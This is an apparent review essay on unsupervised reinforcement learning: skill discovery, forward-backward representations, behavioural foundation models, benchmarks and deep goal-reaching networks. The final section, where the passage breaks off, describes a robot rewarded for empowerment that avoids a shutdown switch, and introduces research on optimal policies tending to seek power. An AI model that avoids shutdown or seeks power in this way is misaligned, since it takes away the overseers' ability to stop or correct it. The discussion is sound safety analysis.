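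Continuous spaces are a more serious difficulty. A robot on an open floor almost never reaches an exact point, so the success rate in these theorems is generally zero. The designer could divide the floor into cells, but the results would then depend on cell size. If a robot always reaches the right cell, the cell it reaches carries 6.6 bits of information about the goal when there are 100 cells and 13.3 bits when there are 10,000, even if the robot's movements are the same. Modirshanechi and colleagues expect their account of goal sensitivity to extend to continuous spaces under suitable continuity assumptions, but think the link with skill learning may need stronger assumptions.

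The fixed-guess argument works in continuous spaces because it uses probability densities, but its reward has the drawbacks of straight-line distance. Pong and colleagues also work with continuous states, but they must assume that the set of valid states has a finite volume, since otherwise there would be no uniform distribution of goals.

In practice, goals often specify only part of the state. Modirshanechi and colleagues suggest measuring the mutual information between the skill and only those features that matter for the goal. If the user of the five-action robot doesn't care which image appears, the four images count as one outcome, making five in total. The robot can then reach every goal with certainty. Goal reaching, mutual information and state entropy now all lead it to choose the screen a fifth of the time, and each outcome carries log₂ 5 bits without any noise. This agreement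 depends on a person having decided that the images don't matter.

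## Which later tasks can such training prepare an agent for?

Goal-reaching doesn't cover every task, as Levine concedes. For some reward functions, no single outcome earns the most reward, so no choice of goal will make the agent do what the user wants.

Suppose a robot can reach a prize in two steps through a muddy square or in four steps over three clean squares. It can wait at any square or move on, but it can't turn back. It loses 5 for stepping into the mud and gains 10 for reaching the prize, with a discount of 0.9 for each step after the first. The muddy route returns −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4, and the clean one returns 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. But a policy trained to reach the prize as early as possible takes the muddy route, because its training objective doesn't include the penalty for mud.

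The user could respond by sending the robot to a waypoint, the first clean square, and then to the prize. This works only because the user has already compared the routes. If the mud penalty were 1 instead of 5, the muddy route would return 8 and be better. The routes have equal returns at a penalty of 1.71, so whoever picks the waypoint has to know the reward, the discount and the length of both routes, which amounts to solving the task. A second policy could learn to choose waypoints, but it would have to be retrained for each reward.

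Levine suggests that a goal-reaching policy may still have learned features that fine-tuning could quickly adapt to such a task. He leaves open whether a more universal objective could remove the limitation.

### The geometry of policies

A skill can be any behaviour. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, by Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, examines whether this lets skills avoid the problem. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are its state occupancies. In the world with a hall and four rooms, at γ = 0.9, the policy that goes to A and stays there is the point (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0, 0).

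Any mixture of achievable occupancies is also achievable, so the points fill a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces and corners, called *vertices*. A reward function that depends only on the state is a direction in the same space, and a policy's return is proportional to how far its point lies in that direction. A vertex is always furthest, possibly tied with other points, so every such reward has an optimal policy at a vertex. Every vertex is also optimal for some reward. The four-room world has five vertices, one for waiting in the hall and one for each room, where the robot goes straight there and stays. The occupancy of a robot that alternates between A and B lies on the edge between the vertices for A and B.

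An ideal set of skills would include one policy for every vertex, but maximising mutual information between the skill and the visited states doesn't generally achieve this. The objective gives positive probability only to policies at the vertices whose occupancies have the greatest KL divergence from the average occupancy of all the skills. With |S| states, this allows at most |S| distinct skills, unless an extra vertex happens to lie at exactly the same divergence. The average has |S| − 1 free coordinates, the shared divergence is one more unknown, and each skill adds an equation that these unknowns must satisfy. Additional codes only duplicate existing skills.

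A world can have up to |A|^|S| vertices, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With six states and three actions, that is up to 729 vertices but at most six skills.

The muddy world has six states and only seven vertices, yet the objective still misses one. The table shows the optimal skill probabilities at γ = 0.9, if the robot stays at the prize once it arrives:

| Behaviour | Probability as a skill | Divergence from the average |
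|---|---|---|
| Wait at the start | 19% | 1.89 bits |
| Stop in the mud | 19% | 1.89 bits |
| Stop at the first clean square | 18% | 1.89 bits |
| Stop at the second clean square | 15% | 1.89 bits |
| Stop at the third clean square | 13% | 1.89 bits |
| Reach the prize through the mud | 16% | 1.89 bits |
| Reach the prize by the clean route | 0% | 1.20 bits |

The learned skills do not include the clean route, which is the behaviour the user wanted. That route shares its squares with three other skills and its destination with a fourth, so it is too close to the average to get its own code.

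Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine knew of no algorithm that finds every vertex. Including actions in the outcome raises the limit to |S| × |A| skills, but in their worked example it still covered only three of six vertices. Rewarding the agent for one state-action pair at a time can also miss the best policy. In a world with three states, a user might be equally happy with the agent in state 1 or state 2. Under the best policy, the agent stays in whichever of those states it is already in, but an agent trained on a single pair always tries to return to it.

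### A good place to start learning

The same paper also has a positive result, which concerns the average occupancy of the skills, ρ. Suppose an adversary picks a reward r, and the agent then moves from ρ to a new occupancy ρ*. It pays for any reward it fails to earn, its *regret*, and for the distance it has moved:

$$\underbrace{\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r]}_{\text{regret}}+D(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho)$$

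Here ρ⁺ ranges over all achievable occupancies. The average occupancy of the best mutual-information skills minimizes this cost in the worst case, and the worst-case cost then equals the mutual information.

Spreading skills apart also gives the agent a good starting point for later tasks, because the average of the most distant policies is the point with the smallest maximum distance to any policy. In the muddy world, no policy is more than 1.89 bits from this average. The clean route, which is not one of the learned skills, is 1.20 bits away, so an agent that starts from the average is closer to it than to any skill it has learned.

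However, the theorem assumes that the agent can adapt by taking one exact step in the space of occupancies, as if it could simply decide to spend more time on the clean squares. A real agent changes the parameters of a neural network, and it usually has to explore to find out how each change affects the states it visits. The theorem leaves out the work of collecting that data, estimating occupancies and finding the right parameters. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine acknowledge that this model of learning is somewhat unrealistic. The result is a reason to use skills as a starting point for training, but it doesn't show how much time they save.

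### Preparing for an unknown goal

In *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues (2018) studied *meta-learning*, where an agent practises on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. A person normally designs the practice tasks, but in their method the agent generates them.

In their analysis, the agent explores until it ends an episode at a hidden goal, then returns there in every later episode. If its exploration ends in state g with probability ρ(g), it needs 1/ρ(g) episodes on average to find a goal at g. With four rooms and uniform exploration, it needs four episodes on average, whichever room holds the goal. An agent that ended in room A 70% of the time and in each other room 10% of the time would need ten episodes on average to find a goal in room B. Uniform exploration therefore has the lowest worst-case regret.

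If the agent knows how likely each goal is, it can do better by exploring in proportion to the square root of that probability. Suppose the goal is room A three quarters of the time, and rooms B, C and D each a twelfth of the time. The agent should then try A half the time and each other room a sixth of the time, which takes three episodes on average to find the goal. Trying rooms in proportion to the goal probabilities themselves would take four, the same as uniform exploration.

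Gupta and colleagues maximise the mutual information between a code and the final state. If a policy can reach every state reliably, this spreads the final states evenly, which provides uniformly distributed practice goals without a list of states.

The proof requires deterministic dynamics and a reward only at the last step. It also applies only to learners that do not remember failed attempts. A robot that remembered which rooms it had tried and skipped them would find the goal in 2.5 episodes on average and four at most, whereas the uniform explorer in the proof may take much longer.

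These conditions exclude the muddy world's penalty at step one. Gupta and colleagues therefore extend the argument to tasks that reward the agent only for following one particular trajectory. In a deterministic world, any ordinary reward has an optimal trajectory, so this covers the clean route. But the guarantee becomes very weak. With two choices at each of 20 steps, there are about a million trajectories, so uniform exploration takes about a million episodes to find the right one. An ordinary reward would usually give some guidance along the way, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is generally loose.

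In the experiments, DIAYN's discriminator supplied the practice rewards. A standard method, MAML, then searched for initial network parameters from which the agent could learn each practice task quickly. The test tasks were moving a simulated point to a goal, running with the half-cheetah at a requested speed and walking the ant to a goal. On all three, the agent learned new tasks faster than one that started from scratch or from a policy trained to seek novelty. It also did much better than an agent that fine-tuned the best DIAYN skill. For the point and the half-cheetah, it soon matched an agent that had practised on tasks designed by a person.

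Surprisingly, rewards from an untrained discriminator also helped with the point and the ant, so some of the benefit came just from practising on varied rewards. These tests support the method, but the goal in all three is a final position or a speed. None includes anything like the mud, where how the agent reaches the goal matters as much as the goal itself.

### Successor features

Another approach is to make the reward an input. *Successor features*, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, do this for rewards that depend on a few known features. Suppose a vector φ(s) records whether the robot has just entered the mud and whether it has just arrived at the prize. The agent learns the expected discounted total of each feature under each policy:

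$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\phi(s_{t+1})\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\,a_0=a,\,\pi\right]$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, φ(s)·w, then the return is ψ·w. When the user changes the weights, the agent can score its policies again without new experience:

| Route | Mud | Prize | Return if mud costs 5 | Return if mud costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muddy | 1 | 0.9 | 4 | 8 |
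| Clean | 0 | 0.729 | 7.29 | 7.29 |

This still requires a policy for each route. Borsa and colleagues' *universal* successor features therefore train a family of policies $\pi_z$, one for each set of weights z. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) states that the optimality guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the features. If the user wants the robot to avoid a puddle on the clean route but no feature records puddles, no choice of weights will help.

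### Forward-backward representations

*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) proposed learning the features too. Its *forward-backward representation* (FB) consists of two neural networks. The forward network F describes where the agent will go after taking an action in a given state, and the backward network B describes how the agent can reach a given state.

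Let $M^{\pi}(s,a,s')$ be the expected discounted number of visits to s′ after taking action a in state s and then following policy π. For any reward r, the expected return is a weighted sum of these visits:

$$Q^{\pi}_r(s,a)=\sum_{s'}M^{\pi}(s,a,s')\,r(s')$$

Now take a family of policies $\pi_z$, one for each vector z of d numbers. Let ρ(s′) be the share of state s′ in the training data, and suppose training has found F and B such that

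$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')=F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

Substituting this into the first equation gives

$$Q^{\pi_z}_r(s,a)=F(s,a,z)^{\top}z_r,\qquad z_r=\sum_{s'}\rho(s')\,r(s')\,B(s')$$

The vector $z_r$ summarises the reward. The agent can compute it by averaging r(s′)B(s′) over recorded states. Finally, define each policy to choose the action with the highest score:

$$\pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$$

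When z = $z_r$, this score is the policy's own expected return for the reward r. Since the policy chooses the action with the highest such return in every state, changing its action in any state can't improve it, so the policy is optimal.

In the muddy world, an exact solution could use one number per state. F would list the expected visits to each state and B would identify the state, so $z_r$ would be the list of rewards. Larger worlds need compression, and training determines which differences between states are kept. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that F contains the successor features for a rescaled version of B.

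Training doesn't require any rewards. It draws random vectors z and uses the same kind of recursion as C-learning. One version of the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\bigl(F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')-\gamma\,\bar F(s_1,\pi_z(s_1),z)^{\top}\bar B(s')\bigr)^2\right]-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s_1)\right]$$

where $s_1$ is the next state, s′ is a random state from the data, and the bars mark copies of the networks that the current update leaves unchanged. The last term raises the score of the state that actually came next.

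To send the agent to a state g, the user sets z = B(g). If the agent must also avoid a state m, as in the muddy world, the user sets z = B(g) − λB(m), where λ controls the size of the penalty. Setting z = B(g₁) + B(g₂) sends the agent to the closer of two goals, which the policies trained on a single state-action pair could not do.

Touati and Ollivier tested FB on two mazes, a simulated robot arm and a version of the Atari game Ms. Pacman with 148 possible goal positions. With enough dimensions, FB matched a standard goal-reaching method, and in Ms. Pacman it learned faster than that method did with hindsight relabelling. FB also avoided forbidden positions and found the nearer of two goals, though they showed this only through example runs.

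### The cost of compression

When d is small, the encoded reward is less precise. In a maze, an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal, while d = 75 gave a much sharper value map. Touati and Ollivier expect compression to preserve long-range structure better than local detail. Any part of the reward that is uncorrelated with B has no effect on $z_r$. If B doesn't represent the mud, the agent ignores the penalty for it, however large the penalty is.

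The loss of return is provably at most proportional to the error in F and B, but the constant is large. If the average error is ε, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and γ is 0.99, the agent's return may fall short of the optimum by up to 300ε. An error equal to 1% of the total expected visits corresponds to ε = 1. The bound is then 300, which is uninformative because the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 200.

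Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) show in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. In a continuous world, this number is infinite, so no finite network can represent every reward exactly. With fewer dimensions, the error is arbitrarily large for some rewards.

They also found that the training target moves as the networks learn, because F and the policies depend on each other. The usual proof of convergence therefore doesn't apply, though FB may still converge. In a test with three states and three actions, it hadn't converged after 100,000 updates. Its policies were close to optimal, with a KL divergence of about 0.01, so the test is better evidence of imperfect convergence than of bad behaviour.

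Their alternative, *one-step FB*, learns the expected visits only for the policy that collected the data, then chooses actions that improve on that policy for the given reward. The target no longer moves, and in the same small world the errors fell below one in a million. But a single improvement may not be enough. Suppose the recorded robot always continued through the mud but gave up half the time at each clean square. The clean route would then have returned only 7.29 / 8 ≈ 0.91 on average, compared with 4 for the mud, so one-step FB would choose the mud.

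### Behavioural foundation models

Researchers call an agent a *behavioural foundation model* if it trains without rewards and can then produce a good policy for many different rewards *zero-shot*, meaning without further learning or planning. Besides FB and one-step FB, these models include HILP, which learns a map of states based on distances between them, and TD-JEPA, which, according to *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026), learns features by predicting long-term dynamics.

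Because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results, Zheng and colleagues implemented seven methods themselves and compared them in ten simulated environments. The table shows average zero-shot scores in six of those environments. ICVF is another method that learns distances to goals.

| Environment | FB | One-step FB | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 619 (ICVF) |
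| Half-cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 (ICVF) |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 (ICVF) |
| Ant in a large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 (HILP) |
| Arm moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 30 (HILP) |
| Same arm, from images | 12 | 14 | 13 (TD-JEPA) |

One-step FB scored 1.4 times as high as FB on average across the ten environments, but no method was best in all of them. Both forms of FB almost completely failed to move the cube when given numerical states. Zheng and colleagues suggest that FB reduces a reward for reaching one goal to a single vector, B(g), whereas HILP and ICVF explicitly learn distances to goals. If so, the methods that accept any reward lose some of their ability to do ordinary goal reaching.

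The best-known attempt at a larger scale is Meta Motivo (2025), a model that controls a simulated humanoid. Its method, FB-CPR, adds a discriminator that rewards movements resembling recorded human movements. *Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes its policies as near-optimal across diverse tasks.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) adapted FB-CPR to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in *BFM-Zero*. They trained a policy that controls 29 joints in simulation, using 40 recordings of human movement, each several minutes long, and penalized movements that could damage the robot. The same policy can be given a reward function, a pose to reach or a movement to follow. To follow a movement, the agent adds up the B vectors of the next few poses and updates this sum as it goes.

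A real robot has less information than a simulated one. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the standard zero-shot setting assumes the agent observes the complete state. But the G1's policy receives only 64 measurements at each step, while the simulator's full description has 463. Li and colleagues therefore gave the policy a history of recent measurements and actions. They also varied masses, friction and other physical properties during training so that the policy wouldn't depend on one exact simulation.

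This made the policy usable on the real robot, but its scores in simulation were lower. A version with full information and fixed physics scored 299.3 on average across the reward tasks, while the deployable version scored 221.9 in the simulator used for training and 207.3 in a different one. When the requested poses came from another collection of recordings, the average pose error rose by about a third, but the error in following movements did not. If the first attempt isn't good enough, the agent can search for a better z over a few simulated episodes without retraining its networks. Li and colleagues demonstrated all three kinds of request on the physical robot.

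These results are impressive for a machine with so many joints, but they depended on recordings and safety penalties supplied by people, as well as on a general objective. The model may be less useful for tasks that require movements unlike those in the recordings.

Some requests can't be expressed as a reward on states. Suppose a user wants the robot to spend equal time in each of the four rooms. If every room gives the same reward, this patrol scores no better than standing in A forever, and an unequal reward favours some rooms over others. In the polytope, the even patrol isn't a vertex, so no reward makes it the only optimal policy. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) aims to extend FB to this broader class of objectives.

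## How do the objectives perform in side-by-side tests and at larger scale?

In most of the experiments described so far, the inventors of a new method chose both the rival methods and the tasks. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) tests eight existing methods with one procedure, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. It uses three simulated bodies with four tasks each. A two-legged walker that moves in a vertical plane has to stand, walk, run or flip. A four-legged robot has to stand, walk, run or jump, and a robot arm has to reach one of four positions.

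1. The agent trains for up to 2 million steps on the method's own reward, without a task.
2. It then receives the reward for one task and trains for another 100,000 steps, starting from the networks it already has.
3. Its score counts as a percentage of what an ordinary agent achieves after 2 million steps on that task. A method solves the benchmark if it gets close to 100%.

All eight methods use the same learning algorithm and differ only in their reward. Laskin and colleagues sort them into three groups:

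| Group | Methods | What they reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based | Inverse-dynamics curiosity, disagreement, random network distillation | Prediction error or disagreement |
| Data-based | APT, ProtoRL | Entropy of the visited states |
| Competence-based | DIAYN, APS, SMM | Mutual information between states and a skill code |

The knowledge-based and data-based methods both aim for coverage. ProtoRL estimates entropy from distances to the centres of state clusters, and APS combines APT's entropy reward with a reward for reaching states that are predictable from the skill code. The benchmark leaves out goal-reaching methods, so it compares only two of Levine's three candidates.

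### Which methods did best

No method solved the benchmark, and the best scored 40% to 70%. After 2 million steps of pretraining, APT and ProtoRL led with numerical states, while inverse-dynamics curiosity led with camera images. Most methods lost 20% to 50% of their score when learning from images. With numerical states, an agent with no pretraining did about as well as most of the pretrained ones.

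Laskin and colleagues report that the competence-based methods did worst as a group and that none of them had the highest average score on any task. But this ranking depends on how long the agents pretrain. The table shows some scores with numerical states after only 100,000 steps of pretraining:

| Task | No pretraining | Random network distillation | APT | DIAYN | APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
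| Walker: run | 325 | 437 | 424 | 259 | 428 |
| Four-legged robot: walk | 229 | 229 | 173 | 193 | 664 |
| Arm: reach top left | 116 | 141 | 136 | 26 | 153 |

At this stage APS, a competence-based method, had the highest average on eight of the twelve tasks. Pretraining with DIAYN gave worse results than no pretraining on ten of them. With longer pretraining, performance stayed flat or fell in nine of the 18 combinations of method group, body and type of input. Laskin and colleagues consider this potentially the biggest drawback of the methods. It is also a serious problem for Levine's argument, which relies on agents improving as they gather more experience.

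### Was the comparison fair?

Using the same learning algorithm for every method removes one common source of unfairness, but the tuning may have introduced another. Laskin and colleagues tried several settings for each method and kept the ones that performed best. If they measured performance on the test tasks, they used information that an agent without a task would not have.

The procedure may also put skill learning at a disadvantage. A user who knows which skills are useful could start from the best one, as Eysenbach and colleagues did with DIAYN. Laskin and colleagues acknowledge that better ways of fine-tuning probably exist, particularly for skill-learning methods.

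The score also leaves out the pretraining steps. An agent that trained directly on a task for 2 million steps would score 100% by definition, so pretraining for the same number of steps is worthwhile only if the agent has several tasks to learn. For the walker's four tasks, direct training takes 8 million steps, while pretraining once and fine-tuning four times takes 2.4 million, but the pretrained agent ends up with much lower scores.

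### What later methods changed

Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CIC*, introduced Contrastive Intrinsic Control, which made skill learning competitive. On the same benchmark, CIC scored 1.79 times as high as earlier skill-learning methods and 1.18 times as high as the next-best exploration method. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) gives its objective as

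$$H_{\text{near}}(\tau)+\mathbb{E}\left[q(\tau_i,z_i)-\log\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,q(\tau_j,z_i)}\right]$$

Here τ is a transition from one state to the next, z is the skill code, and q is a learned score for how well τ and z match. $H_{\text{near}}$ is a nearest-neighbour estimate of entropy, as in APT. The term in brackets is high when a transition matches its own code better than other transitions do.

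CIC's full expression estimates mutual information, but CIC uses its two parts differently. The contrastive part trains the network that turns transitions into vectors, and the policy's reward is the entropy of those vectors. The policy is therefore trained on a coverage objective, in a space that the skill codes helped shape. CIC's high score supports combining the two ideas, but it is little evidence that recognisable skills are enough on their own.

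*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports near-optimal scores when learning from images, the setting where the original methods had done worst. Its agent also learns a model of the environment, which it can keep using when the task arrives. The paper notes that a weakness in the benchmark helps such agents, because the environment is almost identical in pretraining and fine-tuning. Only the reward changes, so a model of how the walker's legs move remains correct. Pretraining still helped in a separate test with visual changes and other disturbances, but the paper says real-world use would require additional precautions.

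Much of the later work uses other measures. METRA and its successors mainly measure how much ground an agent covers and how often it reaches goals, while Zheng and colleagues compare zero-shot scores. These measures suit each method's purpose, but they make it hard to tell whether a skill learner from 2026 would beat a curiosity-driven agent from 2021 on the same later task.

### Is broad data enough?

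A coverage method could be useful even if its policy is a poor starting point, because the data it collects can train a different policy. ExORL, from *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022), tests this. Exploration methods first collect data without a task. The experimenters then add a task's reward to every recorded step and train a new policy offline. On this data, ordinary off-policy algorithms matched or outperformed algorithms designed for offline learning.

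Those special algorithms mainly guard against overestimating the value of actions that the data doesn't contain. ExORL's result is probably due to broad exploration leaving out fewer actions. This supports Levine's view of exploration as a way to collect data for another objective. However, his robot would learn from recordings of its everyday jobs, which are much narrower than exploration data.

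### Learning to reach goals from a robot's old recordings

*Actionable Models* (Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues, 2021), which Levine co-wrote, tested something close to his proposal. It used more than 800,000 recorded attempts by seven robot arms, equivalent to over six months of continuous operation. The arms had been learning 12 grasping and placing tasks from ordinary rewards, not trying to reach goal images, and their success rates ranged from 5% to 55%.

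The method cuts each recording at a random point and treats the last image before the cut as the goal. A network Q(s, a, g) then learns to estimate the discounted probability of reaching goal g after taking action a in state s. But this relabelling produces only successful examples, so a network that predicts success for every action fits the data perfectly. Because the agent learns offline, it can't discover this error by trying the actions itself.

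Chebotar and colleagues therefore assume that an action fails unless the recordings show otherwise. For each recorded action a, the method also draws a different action ã and trains its value towards zero:

$$\bigl(Q(s,a,g)-y\bigr)^2+Q(s,\tilde a,g)^2$$

The target y is 1 if the next state is the goal, and otherwise the discounted value of the next state. When sampling ã, the method favors actions that currently have high values, because the policy would choose those, and skips actions nearly identical to the recorded one. The assumption is cautious and sometimes wrong, since an untried action might have worked just as well.

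A goal may also require steps from different recordings. One might end with a cup in the gripper, and another might start there and end with the cup on a plate. *Goal chaining* connects them by also giving recordings random goals from the whole dataset. If a recording doesn't reach its new goal, the reward for its last step is the network's estimated value for reaching that goal from there. For example, if that value is 0.8 for getting from a held cup to "cup on plate", the last step of the first recording gets a reward of 0.8.

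One policy, trained on all the recordings, then controlled a real arm in 50 trials of each skill:

| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Grasp the object shown in the goal image | 92% |
| Move up to two objects to within 5 cm of the positions shown | 74% |
| Put an object in a container | 66% |

Relabelling without the extra actions succeeded 0% of the time on all three tasks, and turning off goal chaining reduced success on the container task from 66% to 8%. These effects are very large, even allowing for the small number of trials. In simulation, a common alternative that treated random images from the dataset as goals the robot had missed learned only the easiest of four tasks. Many of those images were unrelated to the recording, so they did not help the network distinguish good actions from bad ones.

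Chebotar and colleagues also fine-tuned the trained network on fewer than 10,000 attempts with ordinary task rewards. Pretraining raised the success rate for grasping a particular box from 0% to 27%, a banana from 4% to 20%, and a milk carton from 1% to 20%. This supports Levine's suggestion that goal-reaching would teach features useful for other rewards, although the new tasks still involved grasping.

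The experiment is good evidence that a robot can reuse recordings for goals nobody had in mind when making them. But people had written the 12 rewards that made the arms grasp and place things. A robot that had only waved its arm would have produced data that was much less useful. The user also had to provide a goal image from the same scene, which the experimenters made by arranging the objects, taking a picture and then moving them again. And the method couldn't rearrange many objects in a single attempt.

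### Long horizons in recorded data

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) provides simulated tasks and recordings for comparing offline goal-reaching methods. Some of its tests require *stitching*, or combining parts of different recordings, as goal chaining does, to reach a goal that no single recording reaches.

More data does not remove the difficulty of distant goals. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), Park, Frans and colleagues trained offline methods on up to 1,000 times as much data as usual. Many still levelled off well below the best possible performance, and the paper identifies the length of the task as the main cause. In ordinary value learning, each estimate depends on the estimate one step later, so information about a goal 1,000 steps away passes through 1,000 estimates, each with its own error. If the agent learned in jumps of 50 steps, the information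 would pass through only 20. Techniques that shortened the horizon improved results substantially.

### Networks with up to 1,024 layers

Reinforcement learning usually uses neural networks with only about two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) made contrastive reinforcement learning work with far deeper networks. To keep training stable, they normalised the values within each layer and added each block's input to its output, so that each block only has to learn a correction to its input.

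They tested ten simulated tasks in which an arm had to move objects, a four-legged ant had to get through mazes, and a humanoid had to reach a target, with or without a maze. Unlike Chebotar and colleagues' robots, these agents collected their own data. The score is the number of steps out of 1,000 that the agent spends near its goal:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
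| Arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 | 2.5 times |
| Arm, hard bin picking | 38 | 219 | 5.7 times |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3 times |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 times |
| Humanoid, no maze | 12.6 | 649 | 52 times |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50 times |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051 times |

Wang and colleagues summarise the gains as 2 to 50 times, but ratios mean little when the shallow network scores almost zero. The humanoid in the big maze improved a thousandfold but still spent only 59 of 1,000 steps near its goal. Without a maze, it went from 12.6 steps near the goal to 649, which is much more impressive because it went from failing to mostly succeeding.

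Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the target, but with 16 it walked upright. In the U-shaped maze, a humanoid with 64 layers struggled to get around the wall and collapsed. With 256 layers, it learned to lever itself over the wall, or to sit on top and wriggle across. Going over the wall counted as full success because the score depended only on being near the goal. Performance in this maze was even higher with 1,024 layers, although the policy network had to stay at 512 because training became unstable when it was deeper.

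Wang and colleagues also tested whether deep networks explore better or learn more from the same data. One agent collected all the data, and two others, one deep and one shallow, learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. Depth therefore helps with both exploration and learning, but a deep network cannot make up for data that covers too little.

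In another test, the ant practised only on goals up to 3 units from its start and then had to reach goals up to about 6 units away. With a 4-layer network it reached only the nearest goals, while with 64 layers it sometimes reached the furthest. This is evidence of some stitching, though only over a short distance.

The deep contrastive agent outperformed five other goal-reaching methods on eight of the ten tasks. On the other two, both humanoid mazes, an ordinary algorithm called SAC did at least as well. Extra depth did not help SAC, with or without hindsight relabelling, so depth alone does not explain the contrastive agent's gains.

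The improvement requires a lot of computation and experience. Training in the U-shaped maze took about 3 hours with 4 layers and 134 hours with 1,024. The agents also took 100 to 400 million steps, compared with at most 2 million in the 2021 benchmark's pretraining. A real robot acting ten times a second would need almost four months, running continuously, to take 100 million steps.

Recorded data would avoid that drawback, but Wang and colleagues found little evidence that depth helps contrastive learning offline. When depth increased from 4 to 64 layers, performance fell drastically in two of three OGBench environments and rose slightly in the third. Scaling only some of the networks didn't fix this. Levine's proposal depends on combining offline learning with large models, which this experiment failed to do.

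### Similar scaling without a contrastive loss

*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (SRL) also benefits from depth, but its network learns to predict when the agent will arrive at the goal. For each future step k, it estimates h(k), the probability that the agent arrives at that step if it hasn't arrived before. The probability that it is still on its way after step t is

$$\Pr(T>t)=\prod_{k=0}^{t}\bigl(1-h(k)\bigr)$$

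where T is the arrival time. If h is always 10%, this falls from 90% to 81% and then 73%. The policy minimises the discounted sum of these probabilities, which makes it arrive early. Failed runs are informative too, because a run that ends after 500 steps without reaching the goal shows that arrival would have taken longer than that.

A 32-layer SRL agent clearly outperformed the 64-layer contrastive agent on seven of 12 tasks. In the ant mazes, it spent about 800 of 1,000 steps at the goal, close to the maximum because the ant needs about 200 steps to get there. The two methods did about equally well in the humanoid mazes. SRL failed at the hard pushing task because the agent rarely touched the cube while exploring randomly.

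The results also depend on how success is scored. When SRL rewarded only the first arrival, the 32-layer humanoid reached its goal in every run, so it would have scored perfectly on a benchmark that counted only arrivals. But it spent almost no time at the goal, because it lunged at the target and fell. Requiring it to stay for 32 consecutive steps taught it to slow down and keep its balance.

In a maze four times the usual size, SRL still succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the contrastive agent succeeded less than 30%. The paper attributes the gap to the contrastive loss, which pushes the vectors of similar states apart and may destroy the structure needed for planning long routes.

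Part of the difference may come from the discount factor instead. SRL used γ = 0.999 on most tasks, whereas Wang and colleagues list 0.99 for contrastive learning. A goal 800 steps away has a weight of about 0.45 at 0.999 but 0.0003 at 0.99. SRL's control experiments vary the network's depth and the required time at the goal, but not the discount factor, so they cannot separate the effect of the discount factor from that of the loss. SRL also requires a person to choose how long the agent must stay at the goal, and this time differs between tasks.

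### The choice of test tasks

None of these tests compares all three of Levine's candidates with the same data and training budget. The 2021 benchmark leaves out goal-reaching, and the studies of deep networks compare only goal-reaching methods, in environments where the designers chose the practice goals. A high score for a deep contrastive agent therefore doesn't show whether it would outperform a deep skill learner.

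All the bodies were simulated except Chebotar and colleagues' robot arms, and most had modest state spaces. Wang and colleagues' agents received between 17 and 268 numbers at each step. Laskin and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are visually far simpler than real-world robotics and involve far fewer possible situations.

The tasks also reward a narrow range of abilities. For a four-legged robot, the 2021 benchmark tests standing, walking, running and jumping. A method that taught the robot to run quickly would probably score higher than one that taught it to open doors, carry boxes and climb stairs but only walk slowly. Levine wants agents that can control the world in as many ways as possible, and counting those ways would require a measure of variety. Laskin and colleagues considered measuring the variety of the data each agent collected, but decided a general method would be hard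 to produce.

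## What are the risks of rewarding control over outcomes, and how can people steer it?

Levine calls goal-reaching "well-aligned" because the training objective is close to the tasks a system will perform later. In AI safety, "aligned" usually means that a system's aims match what people want. A robot that has practised reaching every state can be aligned in the first sense but not the second, because it is as well prepared to throw a cup through a window as to put it on a shelf.

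### Does rewarding control lead to power-seeking?

An agent that is rewarded for empowerment has a direct incentive to keep its options open. Suppose the hall contains a switch that turns the robot off for good. The robot's empowerment is zero once it is off, so if it is rewarded for empowerment at every step, it will avoid the switch.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied whether ordinary rewards have a similar effect. They measure the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there under many possible reward functions:

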